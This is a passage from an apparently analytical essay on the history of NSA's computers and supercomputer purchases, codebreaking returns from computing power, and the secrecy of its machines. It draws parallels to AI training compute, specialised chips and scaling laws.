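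In a talk at the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, estimated that fetching and decoding a simple arithmetic instruction used about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. For a matrix instruction, which sets off many multiplications at once, this overhead was only about 22% of the energy of the arithmetic, so a chip that removed it completely would save about 18% of the total for that operation. Dally has an interest in showing that Nvidia's chips are efficient, but his figures explain why the old advantage of fixed circuits has shrunk. Hecate saved time and energy by having no instructions, and most of that saving is no longer available.

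Google designs its own AI chips and makes them more specialized than Nvidia's, so comparing the two helps show how much further specialization could speed up training. Google's Ironwood, announced in April 2025, performs about 4,600 trillion eight-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's B200, a chip of the same generation, performs about 4,500 trillion. These are the manufacturers' peak speeds, and real training runs also depend on memory and on the connections between chips. But Google had the money and strong reason to look for a tenfold gain from further specialization, so the similar speeds suggest that no such gain was available.

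A state could save money by designing its own chips, because Nvidia has recently kept about three-quarters of its revenue after production costs. A government that paid only those costs might get up to four times as many chips for the same budget, not counting design costs and assuming it had access to an advanced chip factory. But each chip would be no faster, so the state would still need about as many chips, and almost as much electricity, as a company doing the same training.

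Larger gains may be possible in running a finished model. In February 2026 the start-up Taalas announced a chip with one small language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built permanently into its circuits. The company claimed that the chip produced about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for a single user, nearly ten times as fast as the best existing hardware. The claim is about the speed of one user's answers, not the total amount of text a data center can produce. Taalas had to store the model's numbers at very low precision, which made its answers somewhat worse.

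The chip has the same weakness as Mamba, because its owner cannot load a new model when the old one goes out of date. It also cannot train a model, since training changes the numbers that Taalas has fixed in the circuits. A state with many such chips could still run a known model on a large scale, or use its output as training data for another model. Inspectors who counted only chips that can train models would miss this capacity.

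## When and why did the agency stop leading the computer industry?

By 1968 the agency had more than 100 computers, which filled five acres of floor space. In his NSA history, Sieg calls them the largest collection of advanced computers in the United States and probably in the world. The claim is about total capacity, and he cites no survey of other large users to support it. The number of machines is also a rough measure of capacity, since they ranged from Harvest to small laboratory computers such as the PDP-1.

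Most of these computers seem to have been models that anyone could buy. The agency had used an IBM 705 since 1956 and was running three IBM 7090s by the end of 1963, so it began using commercial computers before the mid-1960s, when Sieg writes that it started buying them. Sieg adds that the agency was also building its own computers and that its favorite commercial model was the IBM 7010.

The agency adapted these machines mainly by writing software for them. One, the Honeywell 316, took in hand-sent Morse code from 128 sources at once and recorded it on magnetic tape. Boone and Hearn note that another, the UNIVAC 490, included some features of Bogart, the editing computer that the same manufacturer had built for the agency in the 1950s, so the agency was buying a machine that contained some of its own ideas.

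### A faster computer for a tenth of the price

In September 1964, less than three years after Harvest arrived, Control Data Corporation delivered the first CDC 6600. It is generally considered the first successful supercomputer, a term for the fastest scientific computers of their day. The 6600 ran about three times as fast as Stretch, the IBM computer that did Harvest's ordinary calculations. It cost about $2.4 million, compared with about $22 million for Harvest before software.

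Seymour Cray, who designed the 6600, had worked at ERA, the company the Navy's codebreakers had helped to create. Harvest's streaming unit still had no commercial equivalent, so the agency could probably still slide one text past another faster than anyone else. But Harvest was no longer the best single machine for general computing, if it ever had been.

The agency bought a 6600 too. Boone and Hearn call the agency an early customer, while Sieg describes the purchase as part of a move toward supercomputers that was under way by the early 1970s. Neither gives a delivery date. Serial number 7 went to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a civilian weather and climate laboratory in Colorado, according to michalbrennek (2026), in *CDC 7600*, and Control Data eventually sold more than 100 of the machines.

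Cray's next design, the CDC 7600, was the fastest commercial computer from 1969 to 1976. The first went to the Livermore weapons laboratory in January 1969 for $5.1 million (michalbrennek, 2026, *Freon and wire*), and Control Data built about 75. Sieg writes that the agency later bought a "CDC 7700", probably meaning the 7600.

### Who had the first Cray-1?

Cray left Control Data in 1972 and founded Cray Research. Its first computer, the Cray-1, was a vector machine, so one instruction could apply the same operation to a whole list of numbers. Sieg writes that NSA bought the first one in 1976. Boone and Hearn write that Los Alamos and NSA both received Cray-1s that year.

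NSA never owned Cray Research's first machine, serial number 1, which contradicts both accounts. *Serial Number 1 aka SN1* (2021), which reproduces articles from Cray Research's own newsletters, traces its ownership. The machine left the factory on March 5, 1976, and Los Alamos accepted it on April 1 and kept it for 17 months. It then went to Britain, where it had a series of owners, beginning with the European weather forecasting center at Reading, until an engineer switched it off in May 1989.

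Cray Research scrapped the Cray-1 with serial number 2 without delivering it, after NCAR insisted on protection against memory errors. Serial 3, which had this protection, reached NCAR on July 11, 1977. If the company numbered its machines in order, Los Alamos had the only working Cray-1 outside the factory in 1976, so NSA did not receive one that year.

NSA may still have been the first to order a Cray-1. Los Alamos took serial 1 on a six-month trial, and NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3* describes NCAR, which paid $8.86 million, as Cray Research's first official customer. At least one later historian says NSA was really the first customer. If the agency signed a secret contract in 1976, that would fit both this claim and Sieg's statement that it "purchased" a Cray-1 that year.

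Two early Cray-1s have no publicly known owner. Serial 5 is missing from the public record, and serial 7 went to a classified site in the United States. Los Alamos received serial 4 in September 1977, Livermore received serial 6 in May 1978, and a computer services company in Kansas received serial 8 in September 1978. If either serial 5 or serial 7 was NSA's, the agency got its Cray-1 between 18 and 30 months after Los Alamos got its first.

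### Later Crays

The agency was quicker to get the next model, the X-MP, which had more than one processor. Its first X-MP arrived in 1983 and, after an upgrade, could perform 420 million operations a second, compared with a theoretical maximum of 160 million for the Cray-1. NSA's *Computer Development* (2021), a page from the agency's museum, calls it arguably the most powerful computer in the world at the time. That is plausible because the X-MP was the fastest computer Cray Research sold.

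The museum also repeats Sieg's claim that this was the first supercomputer Cray delivered to a customer. As worded, the claim is wrong by seven years and conflicts with Sieg's own statement about the Cray-1. Sieg and the museum may have meant the first X-MP.

The agency kept its X-MP until 1993. By 1989 the European forecasting center had a later version with four processors, twice as many as the agency's. Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory had an X-MP too. By then the agency had also bought newer machines, including two Cray-2s, the fifth and sixth in that series. Livermore and NASA had received theirs in 1985.

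The agency replaced its X-MP with a special large-memory version of the Cray Y-MP. The new machine could perform 2.67 billion operations a second and had 32 gigabytes of memory, which Sieg puts at about 2,000 times the memory of a good personal computer of the time. But Cray Research had a Y-MP with as much memory in its own computer center by mid-1994, and Los Alamos had one with half as much.

### Frostburg

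The agency's best-known computer of the 1990s was Frostburg, a Connection Machine CM-5 from Thinking Machines Corporation. It was massively parallel, meaning that hundreds of processors each worked on part of a problem. The agency installed 256 processing nodes in 1991 and another 256 in 1993. According to Sieg, Frostburg cost $25 million and ran at 65 billion calculations a second.

That speed is a theoretical maximum. TOP500 gives it as 65.54 billion operations a second, but the machine reached only 30.40 billion on the equation-solving test used for the ranking. According to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, Thinking Machines built five of the top ten computers on the first edition of the list. Frostburg ranked fourth on that list.

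| Computer | Rank in June 1993 | Nodes | Theoretical speed (billion operations a second) | Measured speed (billion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos CM-5 | 1 | 1,024 | 131.00 | 59.70 |
| Minnesota Supercomputer Center CM-5 | 2 | 544 | 69.63 | 30.40 |
| NSA CM-5 (Frostburg) | 4 | 512 | 65.54 | 30.40 |

The Los Alamos machine was the same model as NSA's, with twice as many nodes and almost exactly twice the speed (TOP500, *CM-5/1024*). A supercomputer center in Minnesota also had a CM-5 slightly larger than NSA's (TOP500, *CM-5/544*). By June 1994, NCSA, a civilian academic center in Illinois, had one the same size as NSA's (TOP500, 1994).

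The agency seems to have paid roughly the normal price for Frostburg. According to NCAR's *Connection Machine 5*, the center's 32-node machine cost $1.47 million, or about $46,000 a node. At that rate, 512 nodes would have cost about $23.6 million, 6% less than Sieg's figure for Frostburg. The small difference suggests that, unlike with Harvest, the agency did not pay for an extensive redesign.

Harvest had stayed in service for 14 years without a close commercial equivalent. Frostburg fell to ninth place on the list within a year, to 20th by June 1995 and to 83rd by June 1997, its last appearance.

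These are the agency's known supercomputer purchases, with some of the other owners:

| Model | NSA | Others |
|---|---|---|
| CDC 6600 | By the early 1970s at the latest | NCAR (serial 7); more than 100 sold |
| CDC 7600 | Probably 1970s | Livermore, January 1969; about 75 built |
| Cray-1 | Probably 1977 or 1978 | Los Alamos, 1976; NCAR, 1977 |
| Cray X-MP | 1983 | European forecasting center and British weapons laboratory, by 1989 |
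| Cray-2 | Two, about 1985–86 | Livermore and NASA, 1985; University of Stuttgart, 1986 |
| Cray Y-MP, large-memory version | 1993 | Cray Research and Los Alamos, by mid-1994 |
| CM-5 | 1991, doubled in 1993 | Los Alamos and Minnesota, by June 1993 |

There is no good evidence that the agency received the first unit of any of these models, except possibly the X-MP. The agency was an early customer for machines that weapons designers, weather forecasters and universities were buying at about the same time.

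### Still one of the largest users

The agency's total capacity was much harder to match. In July 1994 Gunter Ahrendt, who maintained an unofficial list of the world's most powerful computing sites, ranked them by the combined speed of all their machines, measured in units of one Cray Y-MP processor. In *NSA and CSS Computer Resources*, May (1994) forwarded the top of the ranking to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts.

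- National Aerospace Laboratory, Tokyo: 381
- NSA headquarters, Fort Meade: 196
- Los Alamos: 146
- a site in Dallas, also attributed to NSA: 142

The two NSA entries add up to 338, which is 89% of the Japanese laboratory's total and more than twice Los Alamos's. Sieg claims that the agency's headquarters has the world's largest supercomputing facility. Ahrendt's figures do not support that for 1994, though Fort Meade had more capacity than any other American site on his list.

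Nobody has publicly confirmed the list, and some of its ratings are guesses. One entry, a Cray with 4,096 million words (32 gigabytes) of memory, matches the agency's own account, in which Sieg gives the same size for Barney. Another entry, a Cray-3 at Fort Meade, is probably wrong because the maker never sold one, but removing it would lower the total by only 3%. Ahrendt based the ratings on a test from aircraft design, which may be a poor guide to codebreaking, and the list includes no special-purpose machines.

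The agency may also have owned single machines larger than Frostburg. TOP500 (1995) ranks a Cray T3D, its owner listed only as "Government", fourth in the world, at more than three times Frostburg's measured speed. The Los Angeles Times' *THE Top 10 Computing Powerhouses* (1997) ranks a Cray T3E owned by an unnamed part of the US government second in the world in November 1997. Route Fifty's *U.S. government owns seven of the 10 fastest computers* (2000) counts two classified government machines in the top ten of June 2000. Any of these could have been NSA's. But the T3D and T3E were commercial models. Los Alamos and a center in Pittsburgh each had a T3D with half as many processors as the government's in 1995, and Britain's weather service had a T3E about two-thirds the size of the government's in 1997.

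### Driving, keeping pace and falling behind

The retired officer quoted in the foreword to Burke's history said that the agency drove the computer industry in the early days, kept pace with it in the 1960s, started to lose ground in the 1970s, and struggled to keep up in the 1980s.

Snyder's claim about the early days fits the government as a whole better than it fits the codebreakers. He argued that without government encouragement and money, the industry might have developed years later, but his first example is the Army's need for artillery tables, which led to ENIAC. The agency paid for Atlas II, which became a commercial product, but it took the basic plans for its first computers from university projects.

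"Kept pace" is a fair description of the 1960s on average. The agency began the decade waiting for Harvest, which was ahead of the market at some tasks, and ended it with many ordinary commercial computers.

The summary is less convincing for the 1970s and 1980s if it refers to the best single machine. The agency had lost influence over what companies designed, but it could still buy their computers. It was able to get a Cray-1 within about two and a half years of Los Alamos getting one, and in 1983 it may have had the fastest computer in the world.

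The officer may have meant the agency's everyday computing, which fits his description of the 1980s better. According to Sieg, the agency's mainframes were becoming congested and it began moving staff to personal computers. The IBM PC XT became its standard machine, and AT&T set up a network based on Unix, an operating system developed at the company's Bell Laboratories. Businesses were buying the same equipment, and the agency had little to do with its design.

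Sieg nevertheless concludes that NSA's computers were almost always well ahead of data-processing equipment anywhere else. This is hard to believe after the mid-1960s, when, by his own account, other organizations owned many of the same machines. The claim could still be true of special-purpose machines. Burke writes that these filled the agency's computer building in the 1990s, but few figures for their speed are public.

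### Why the industry pulled ahead

The agency built or commissioned its early computers because nobody was selling what it needed. By the 1970s, scientists and engineers in many fields also wanted extremely fast machines. By 1975, NCAR's 7600 had so much work that researchers found the wait intolerable, and the laboratory asked manufacturers for something faster.

Cray Research had expected to sell perhaps a dozen Cray-1s and priced them accordingly. It sold more than 80, for $5 million to $8 million each. Even at the lowest price, that comes to $400 million, about 18 times what the agency paid for Harvest's hardware. A company with sales on that scale could recover design costs that would have been very hard for one codebreaking agency to justify.

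It is difficult to measure how far the government's share of demand fell. Boone and Hearn say that nobody can assign precise values to what each group of customers contributed to the industry. The Cray-1 gives a partial answer, because enthusiasts have traced the first owners of 41 of the 56 machines with serial numbers up to 57, leaving out the scrapped one:

- US government agencies and government-funded laboratories: 13
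- American companies and computer centers: 13
- foreign owners: 15

Ten of the 13 government machines went to Los Alamos and Livermore, and only one went to a classified site. The government's share would be only half if secret US agencies bought all 15 of the untraced machines, and less than a quarter if they bought none. The government was an unusually good customer for these machines, which were the most expensive scientific computers, so its share of the whole computer market was almost certainly smaller.

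Chips made it even harder to build a leading computer for a single customer. The Army's engineers assembled Abner from tubes, diodes and other parts that they bought or made themselves. By the 1970s, many of these parts were inside integrated circuits, which only a company with a chip factory could make. Even Cray bought the chips for the Cray-1, which used just four types, from Fairchild and Motorola.

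Making chips involves large fixed costs, because a company has to design the chip and prepare a production line before it can sell the first one. Suppose this costs $50 million for a new processor:

- shared among 1,000,000 chips: $50 each
- shared among 1,000 chips: $50,000 each

At the second price, the fixed cost of one chip would exceed what NCAR paid for a complete CM-5 node. Thinking Machines avoided this problem by using SPARC processors, which manufacturers also sold for ordinary workstations, so workstation buyers helped pay for the chips in Frostburg.

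The agency did the same in some of its own machines. In the early 1980s it built Rissman, which processed telemetry, the measurements that a missile or spacecraft sends back by radio. Its circuits were custom-made, but three Intel 8086 microprocessors controlled them, and commercial VAX computers from Digital Equipment Corporation handled storage and other routine work. The 8086 belonged to the same family of chips as the processor in the agency's PC XTs.

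Small orders of simple chips remained affordable, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine for finding DES keys later showed. Fabrication costs therefore did more to end the agency's role in general-purpose computers than its role in machines built to break a single cipher.

The growth of the market also changed what the fastest computers were good at. Most Cray buyers needed arithmetic on long lists of numbers, for weather forecasts or simulations of physical processes. Few had any use for an instruction like Abner's Swish. The agency could buy faster and faster computers from the industry, but still had to pay separately for circuits suited to codebreaking.

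Personal connections weakened too, although they probably mattered less than the money. William Norris, who had worked for the Navy's codebreakers during the war and helped found ERA, ran Control Data until 1986. Boone and Hearn say his retirement ended the last direct link between the industry's top managers and wartime codebreaking. Louis Tordella, a strong supporter of advanced computers, had already retired from the agency in 1974 after 16 years as its deputy director.

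### How the agency responded

In the mid-1980s the agency set up one center for computer security and another, the Supercomputing Research Center, for supercomputer research. The research center looked for designs that companies were not already selling, such as its Splash machine, which was built from reprogrammable chips. Its aim was much narrower than Lightning's.

The agency also supported the supercomputer industry by buying its most expensive products. In Ahrendt's list of July 1994, the thirteen largest sites had 11 Cray C90s with the full 16 processors. Seven of these were at the two sites attributed to NSA, and four more were on order for Dallas. NSA's share of all C90s was smaller than these figures imply, because any organization with only one C90 would have ranked too low to be among the thirteen. But NSA was still a major buyer of top-end supercomputers long after its share of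 the computer industry as a whole had become small.

Tape storage followed a similar course. IBM had developed Tractor, Harvest's automated tape library, for the agency alone. Sieg writes that in later years the agency got most of its tape libraries from Storage Technology Corporation. One of them held 6,000 cartridges of 50 gigabytes each, and a robotic arm could change 175 an hour. Sieg puts its total capacity at 30 terabytes, although that many cartridges would hold 300. Even 30 terabytes is hundreds of times Tractor's capacity.

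The agency tried at least once more to commission a supercomputer that nobody else had ordered. In 1994 it gave a contract to Cray Computer Corporation, a second company founded by Seymour Cray, to join a Cray-3 to a very large number of simple processors built into memory chips. The Supercomputing Research Center had developed the idea. Ahrendt's list includes an NSA machine due in late 1996, which may be the same project. He guessed its rating at 7,407, almost 20 times that of the leading site. Cray Computer Corporation went bankrupt in March 1995, before delivering the machine.

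## Did more computing power break more codes?

Much of the codebreakers' work on Soviet ciphers was already useless when their first computer, Atlas, arrived in December 1950, because the Soviets had replaced their wartime ciphers in 1948. American and British codebreakers had attacked those ciphers together in the mid-1940s, with the British providing much of the cryptanalytic skill and the Americans most of the processing.

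### The Soviet cipher changes of 1948

Johnson (1995), in the internal NSA history *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, dates the change in Soviet communications to August 25, 1948. That day, US Army codebreakers intercepted an order from the chief of the Soviet general staff to send enciphered messages only over land lines. The enciphered radio links went silent one by one, then returned with new ciphers and procedures.

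The codebreakers remembered the day as "Black Friday", but August 25 was a Wednesday. Other NSA accounts give the date as October 29, which was a Friday. The changes began before either date. The Soviets had stopped transmitting with the machine that Hiawatha was meant to attack in April, and Johnson writes that they were showing more concern for security as early as 1946.

In NSA's *Beyond BOURBON* (1995), Michael Peterson writes that American codebreakers first attributed the changes to normal improvement and later leaned towards espionage as the cause. Johnson thinks William Weisband, a Soviet agent who worked for the Army's codebreakers, almost certainly gave away critical information. The Soviets may also have learned from captured German codebreakers which of their own ciphers were weak.

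NSA veterans called the years that followed the "Dark Ages". According to Burke, the new ciphers were far harder to break than Enigma, and the agency could not repeat its wartime success against Japan's diplomatic messages. Staffing was already shifting toward other sources in 1948. Peterson reports that American resources for cryptanalysis of Soviet systems fell by 5% that year, while the number of Russian linguists rose by 131%.

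### What the reviews recommended

Over the next decade, several committees asked whether the government could regain what it had lost.

The first committee, led by the New York lawyer George Brownell, reported in 1952, shortly before NSA was founded. Johnson writes that the story of Black Friday influenced its call for central control, both to renew the attack on difficult ciphers and to make one body responsible for security. The committee also argued forcefully that the agency had too few skilled civilians.

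In 1953 a committee under the physicist H. P. Robertson studied how much signals intelligence could help warn of an attack. It learned that even the most critical information took at least five or six hours to handle after interception. Routine messages took five or six days to get through the Army's communications system. A faster codebreaking computer would not have shortened either delay.

The Hoover Commission, which reviewed the whole government in the mid-1950s, wanted the most ambitious program. It called for an all-out attack on Soviet ciphers, an effort that Sieg's NSA history compares in scope to the atomic bomb project. That call led to Freehand and Lightning.

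William Baker's panel of 1957–58 was much more pessimistic. It warned against basing national strategy "on the hope or expectation that we will be able to read" high-level Soviet codes, but recommended maintaining a cryptanalytic effort to exploit occasional Soviet mistakes.

Johnson describes a second group, strongest at the CIA, who thought nobody could yet know whether the ciphers were breakable. In their view, NSA relied too much on military staff, hired the wrong civilians and had too little money to make a proper attempt. Jack Holtwick, who proposed a massive computer attack in 1956, disagreed with both groups. He expected that breaking a single Soviet system, a scrambler for multichannel radio links, would justify the cost.

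These views can be reconciled. More money and better staff could help codebreakers find any weaknesses in a cipher. But even a very large increase in computing power would have gained them little against a cipher that had no weaknesses and that the Soviets used correctly.

### How much a faster machine gains

Meyer divides solving a cipher into three stages. In diagnosis, the analyst works out what kind of cipher it is. In recovery, the analyst reconstructs its parts, such as the wiring of its wheels or the meanings of its code groups. In setting, the analyst finds where in a known system a particular message begins. Machines were best at setting, because they could try every position. Meyer thought that trying every possibility could never work for recovery, and that machines would probably never do the observing and guessing that came before a test.

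Even when trying everything is possible in principle, the work grows exponentially with the length of the key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the search. The number of extra bits that a hundredfold speedup can cover is:

log₂ 100 = 6.64

Lightning's goal was a thousandfold speedup, which would have made it possible to search keys 9.97 bits longer in the same time. The table compares a machine that can try every 40-bit key in one day with one a hundred times as fast.

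| Key length | First machine | Machine 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 day | 14 minutes |
| 47 bits | 128 days | 31 hours |
| 56 bits | 179 years | 1.8 years |
| 80 bits | 3 billion years | 30 million years |

A faster machine makes a practical difference only for a narrow range of key lengths, because the slower machine can already break shorter keys and neither can break longer ones.

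A cipher's designer can also easily move the cipher out of this range. Adding two wheels with 26 positions each multiplies the number of settings by 676, which more than cancels a hundredfold speedup. The extra wheels make the sender's machine a little heavier and more expensive, but the codebreakers need hundreds of times as much computing power.

A mathematical shortcut can save far more time than a faster computer. If an analyst finds a way to test the two halves of an 80-bit key separately, the search falls from 2⁸⁰ trials to 2 × 2⁴⁰, and the slower machine in the table finishes in two days instead of three billion years. The wartime attack on Enigma used a similar shortcut. Enigma's plugboard could be wired in about 150 trillion ways with ten cables, but the Bombe's circuits could reject a wheel position without trying every wiring.

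Key length is a poor guide to the strength of a badly designed cipher. Meyer's example of a single scrambled alphabet has about as many possible keys as an 88-bit cipher, yet a person can solve it by hand. The exponential growth in possible keys protects only ciphers without such weaknesses, and outsiders do not know how many Soviet ciphers of the 1950s were free of them.

### Venona

The most famous success against Soviet ciphers began with a mistake at a Soviet printing plant. Soviet intelligence officers abroad turned their messages into numbers with a codebook, then added numbers from a pad that they were supposed to use only once. Such a cipher is unbreakable if nobody reuses a pad. For example, if an intercepted group is 4821 and addition ignores carrying:

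- the key 1310 would mean that the code group was 3511
- the key 2704 would mean that it was 2127

Each of the 10,000 possible code groups has a key that produces it, and all the keys are equally likely. A computer could list every possibility but could not tell which one was correct.

In 1943 Richard Hallock, a lieutenant with the Army's codebreakers, checked for reuse anyway. His section ran the beginnings and endings of about 5,000 messages through punched-card machines, and in October it found the first sign that the Soviets had used some pads twice. According to Johnson, the plant had produced duplicate sets of some pads, presumably under pressure from the German advance in 1941, and sent them to offices far apart. The project that followed became known as Venona.

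The analysts found no stretch of key used more than twice, so they never had more than two messages with the same key to compare. Reading the messages took years of work on the codebook, led by the linguist Meredith Gardner. He made early progress through the code groups for "spell" and "end spell", which marked foreign words missing from the codebook. In December 1946 he read part of a message that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb.

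The codebreakers also had help from outside. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, defected in Canada in 1945 and explained how the codebooks and pads worked. The FBI burgled a Soviet trading company in 1944 and took original texts and their enciphered versions. Finnish forces captured partly burned codebooks in 1941, and copies eventually reached Gardner. Even so, each translation took about a year of one person's work.

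Sieg calls Venona one of Atlas's greatest assignments. The computer attacked isologs, which are messages with the same text enciphered in different ways. But since it arrived only in December 1950, it could not have helped to identify two of the best-known spies:

- **Klaus Fuchs:** Gardner's translations pointed to this British atomic scientist, who confessed in January 1950.
- **Julius Rosenberg:** The FBI confirmed his identity in June 1950.

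Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, fled to Moscow in May 1951, so Atlas had at most a few months to help expose him. It may have contributed more to later translations, since the Venona project ran until 1980. Johnson's account of Venona does not mention Atlas.

Venona's success therefore depended most on the duplicated pads, then on Gardner and the other analysts. Machines were essential for finding the reuse, but this was done with ordinary punched-card equipment, years before the agency had its own computer.

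### Messages the Soviets did not encipher

The agency's computers probably helped it more with material that needed no codebreaking. After the war, the Army and Navy spent a little over $200,000 on equipment to intercept Soviet radioprinters, which sent typed text by radio. Much of this traffic was unenciphered. It included telegrams between industrial ministries, research centers and factories. NSA's Peterson reports that the Army had 16 Russian linguists on this work in December 1947 and 111 a year later.

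The codebreakers collected more than they could use. In 1948 the Army's chief codebreaker said they sometimes processed as little as 20% of what they collected. In the mid-1950s, they still processed some kinds of traffic in detail less than half the time. When material was going unprocessed, doubling the amount of text a machine could sort or search could roughly double the amount analysts had a chance to use.

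Johnson writes that the IBM 705 let the agency begin processing the huge volumes of material arriving from new listening posts. An IBM 704 ran Soapflakes, which he believes was the agency's first program for scanning intercepted text for chosen words. Both computers were commercial models. The agency needed a large total capacity for this work, but not better machines than other customers could buy.

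This kind of intelligence produced some of the agency's most useful results. Analysts located the target area for Soviet missile tests partly from a shipment of "pencils" to a port on the Kamchatka Peninsula. The pencils turned out to be poles for a radio antenna. Analysts could also predict missile launches from an enciphered signal called Silver without breaking the cipher, because characters appeared in or disappeared from the channel when a launch was likely.

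In 1960 a national intelligence estimate forecast that the Soviets would have 35 operational missile launchers by midyear. A study group checked this forecast against intercepted communications and older photographs from U-2 spy planes. It found one site that could certainly launch missiles and possibly one to three others. This finding helped end the fear of a "missile gap".

China's high-level ciphers also remained unbroken. Even so, a Defense Department committee under Reuben Robertson estimated in 1958 that communications intelligence provided 90% of what the United States knew about China's air defenses and 75% of what it knew about the Chinese army.

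### The late 1970s

The third volume of Johnson's history, which covers 1972 to 1980, is the main official source for a reported improvement in results against Soviet ciphers in the late 1970s. NSA heavily redacted the history, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that requested its release. The improvement is therefore much harder to explain than Venona.

The dates are consistent with faster computers having helped, since the agency probably received its first Cray-1 in 1977 or 1978, but they are equally consistent with a new mathematical method or careless Soviet operators. These causes could also have worked together. A faster computer would have helped most if analysts had already found a weakness that reduced the search to one slightly too large for older machines.

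### Does AI give better returns?

Codebreakers got nothing for most unsuccessful searches, but an AI developer gets some improvement from almost any increase in training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results. The formula gives a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

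loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The compute required is proportional to *N* × *D*, so a hundredfold increase pays for ten times as many of each. The 1.69 remains however much compute the developer uses. Starting from the team's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the other two terms change as follows:

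- at Chinchilla's size: 0.247
- with 100 times the compute: 0.124

The hundredfold increase halves the part of the loss that compute can remove. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found problems with the original fit, but its corrected formula gives a slightly larger drop.

Loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the formula leaves out later stages of training. Test results give more direct evidence. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the results of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, and attributed 80–90% of the differences in performance among the leading models to training compute. Better methods mattered more for smaller models, where some companies needed much less compute than others to reach the same performance.

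Returns diminish in AI as in codebreaking, because each further step takes a large multiple of the compute. But having too little compute is a bigger problem for a codebreaker than for an AI developer. A codebreaker who can search only a tenth of the possible keys has a one-in-ten chance of finding the right one and otherwise learns almost nothing. A developer with a tenth of Chinchilla's compute would still have a working model, and by the 2022 formula its removable loss would be about 40% higher. Hidden AI compute could therefore be valuable even if it were much smaller than the largest commercial stock.

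A lead in AI computing power is also harder for an opponent to cancel. The Soviets could defeat a codebreaking machine that was a hundred times faster by making a small change to their ciphers. A country that wants to match a rival's AI models has to obtain a comparable amount of computing power, unless it can find more efficient methods or copy its rival's.

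## How secret was the lead?

The Soviets could strengthen a cipher without knowing which computers the agency owned, but knowing would have helped them decide how strong to make it. The agency could try to hide that a machine existed, who owned it, what it did and how well it worked, but it seldom hid all four.

### Atlas under other names

Two years before ERA delivered Atlas in December 1950, it described a similar computer to the National Bureau of Standards, according to Snyder. In August 1946, ERA began studying magnetic drums, which Atlas later used for its memory, and J. M. Coombs described the work at a national electronics conference in 1947. The commercial version of Atlas II was on the market by the mid-1950s.

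The codebreakers used Abel, the slow relay copy of Atlas that they had built for training, for almost two years. They then gave it to the Office of Naval Research for a logistics project at George Washington University. J. Jay Wolf described the machine under its new name, the "ONR Relay Computer", in a mathematical journal in 1952.

All this revealed much of Atlas's design, but not how the codebreakers used it. Drew Pearson's 1950 column had linked ERA to the Navy, but the Navy could have used a computer for many purposes.

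### Harvest in public

IBM's designers described Harvest in public almost two years before the company delivered it. "The Harvest System", by Paul Herwitz and James Pomerene, was a paper for a May 1960 conference in San Francisco (listed in the computer science index dblp under *IRE-AIEE-ACM Computer Conference (Western) 1960*). They wrote that IBM was building the machine under contracts with "the Government", but did not name the agency.

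They explained how the streaming unit worked and gave its speed as about four million characters a second, slightly more than the finished machine achieved.

Herwitz and Pomerene wrote about finding patterns in large amounts of non-numeric information, and did not mention codebreaking. Their most detailed example was a program for converting Roman numerals. To turn DCLXXVIII into 678, the machine looked up one letter at a time, and each result determined which table it used next. The job took 18 small tables but only one instruction. The same instruction would suit a cipher that changes its alphabet at every letter, because a programmer could give each alphabet its own table.

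The paper's description of how Harvest scored pairs of characters was more revealing. If two identical letters score 1 and any other pair scores 0, the total is the number of matches, which codebreakers use to test for depth. Giving rarer letters larger scores makes the test more sensitive. A foreign codebreaker could probably have guessed what the machine was for, although businesses and scientists also had reasons to compare long strings of data.

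In 1962 IBM's designers published *Planning a Computer System*, a book about Stretch. Its chapter "A Non-Arithmetic Extension" describes Harvest's design. Snyder told readers in 1977 that the chapter described the agency's machine, so he evidently thought they might not know.

The agency kept its own assessment of the design secret for much longer. It declassified many of its Harvest papers in 2010, when the machine's basic design had been public for fifty years. fpgacpu.ca's *HARVEST Documents (Reading)* lists several from the 1957 evaluation, including guidelines for the evaluators, a statement of the problem under evaluation and a list of changes to the design.

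### Machines that contained the method

ERA and IBM also built special-purpose machines for the agency but did not sell commercial versions of them. Snyder's 1977 article described two, Goldberg and Demon. He called Goldberg a comparator with statistical capabilities and said Demon performed a specialized kind of table lookup. He did not name a target for either.

Burke explains that a special-purpose codebreaking machine is designed around a particular method of attack. Disclosing more than the machine's cover name could reveal what method the agency was using, and against whom. On a general-purpose computer, the method is in the program, so the agency could admit to owning Atlas without revealing how it attacked any cipher.

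Burke had to promise not to publish without the approval of the agency's censors. He finished his history in 2002, and the agency classified it top secret. Someone requested its release in August 2012, and the agency released part of it in May 2013. Even the table of contents in the released version has gaps. In the chapter on machines of the late 1940s, one heading reads "The Grand", then a blank, then "Machine".

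### Secret purchases of public machines

By the 1970s, the agency was buying supercomputers that their makers advertised publicly, though it could still hide the purchases and the programs it ran on them. James Bamford reported in *The Puzzle Palace* (1982) that the agency had a Cray-1, but the public record still does not show which one.

TOP500's rankings in the 1990s named the agency as the owner of Frostburg, but listed the owner of a faster Cray only as "Government".

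Anyone who knew a computer's model could look up its speed, so outsiders estimating NSA's total capacity mainly needed to know how many machines it had. That count could be uncertain. In Gunter Ahrendt's 1994 estimate, a Dallas site that he attributed to NSA made up 42% of the agency's total.

The dates below show roughly when outsiders could learn each fact. Rumors and press reports may have come earlier.

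| Machine | That it existed | Who owned it | What it did | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Similar design described in 1948; commercial versions in the 1950s | 1977 | Partly, in later histories | Basic speed, through the commercial versions |
| Harvest | 1960 | "The Government" in 1960; NSA in 1977 | In general terms in 1977; more in 2010 and 2013 | Planned speed in 1960; evaluation papers in 2010 |
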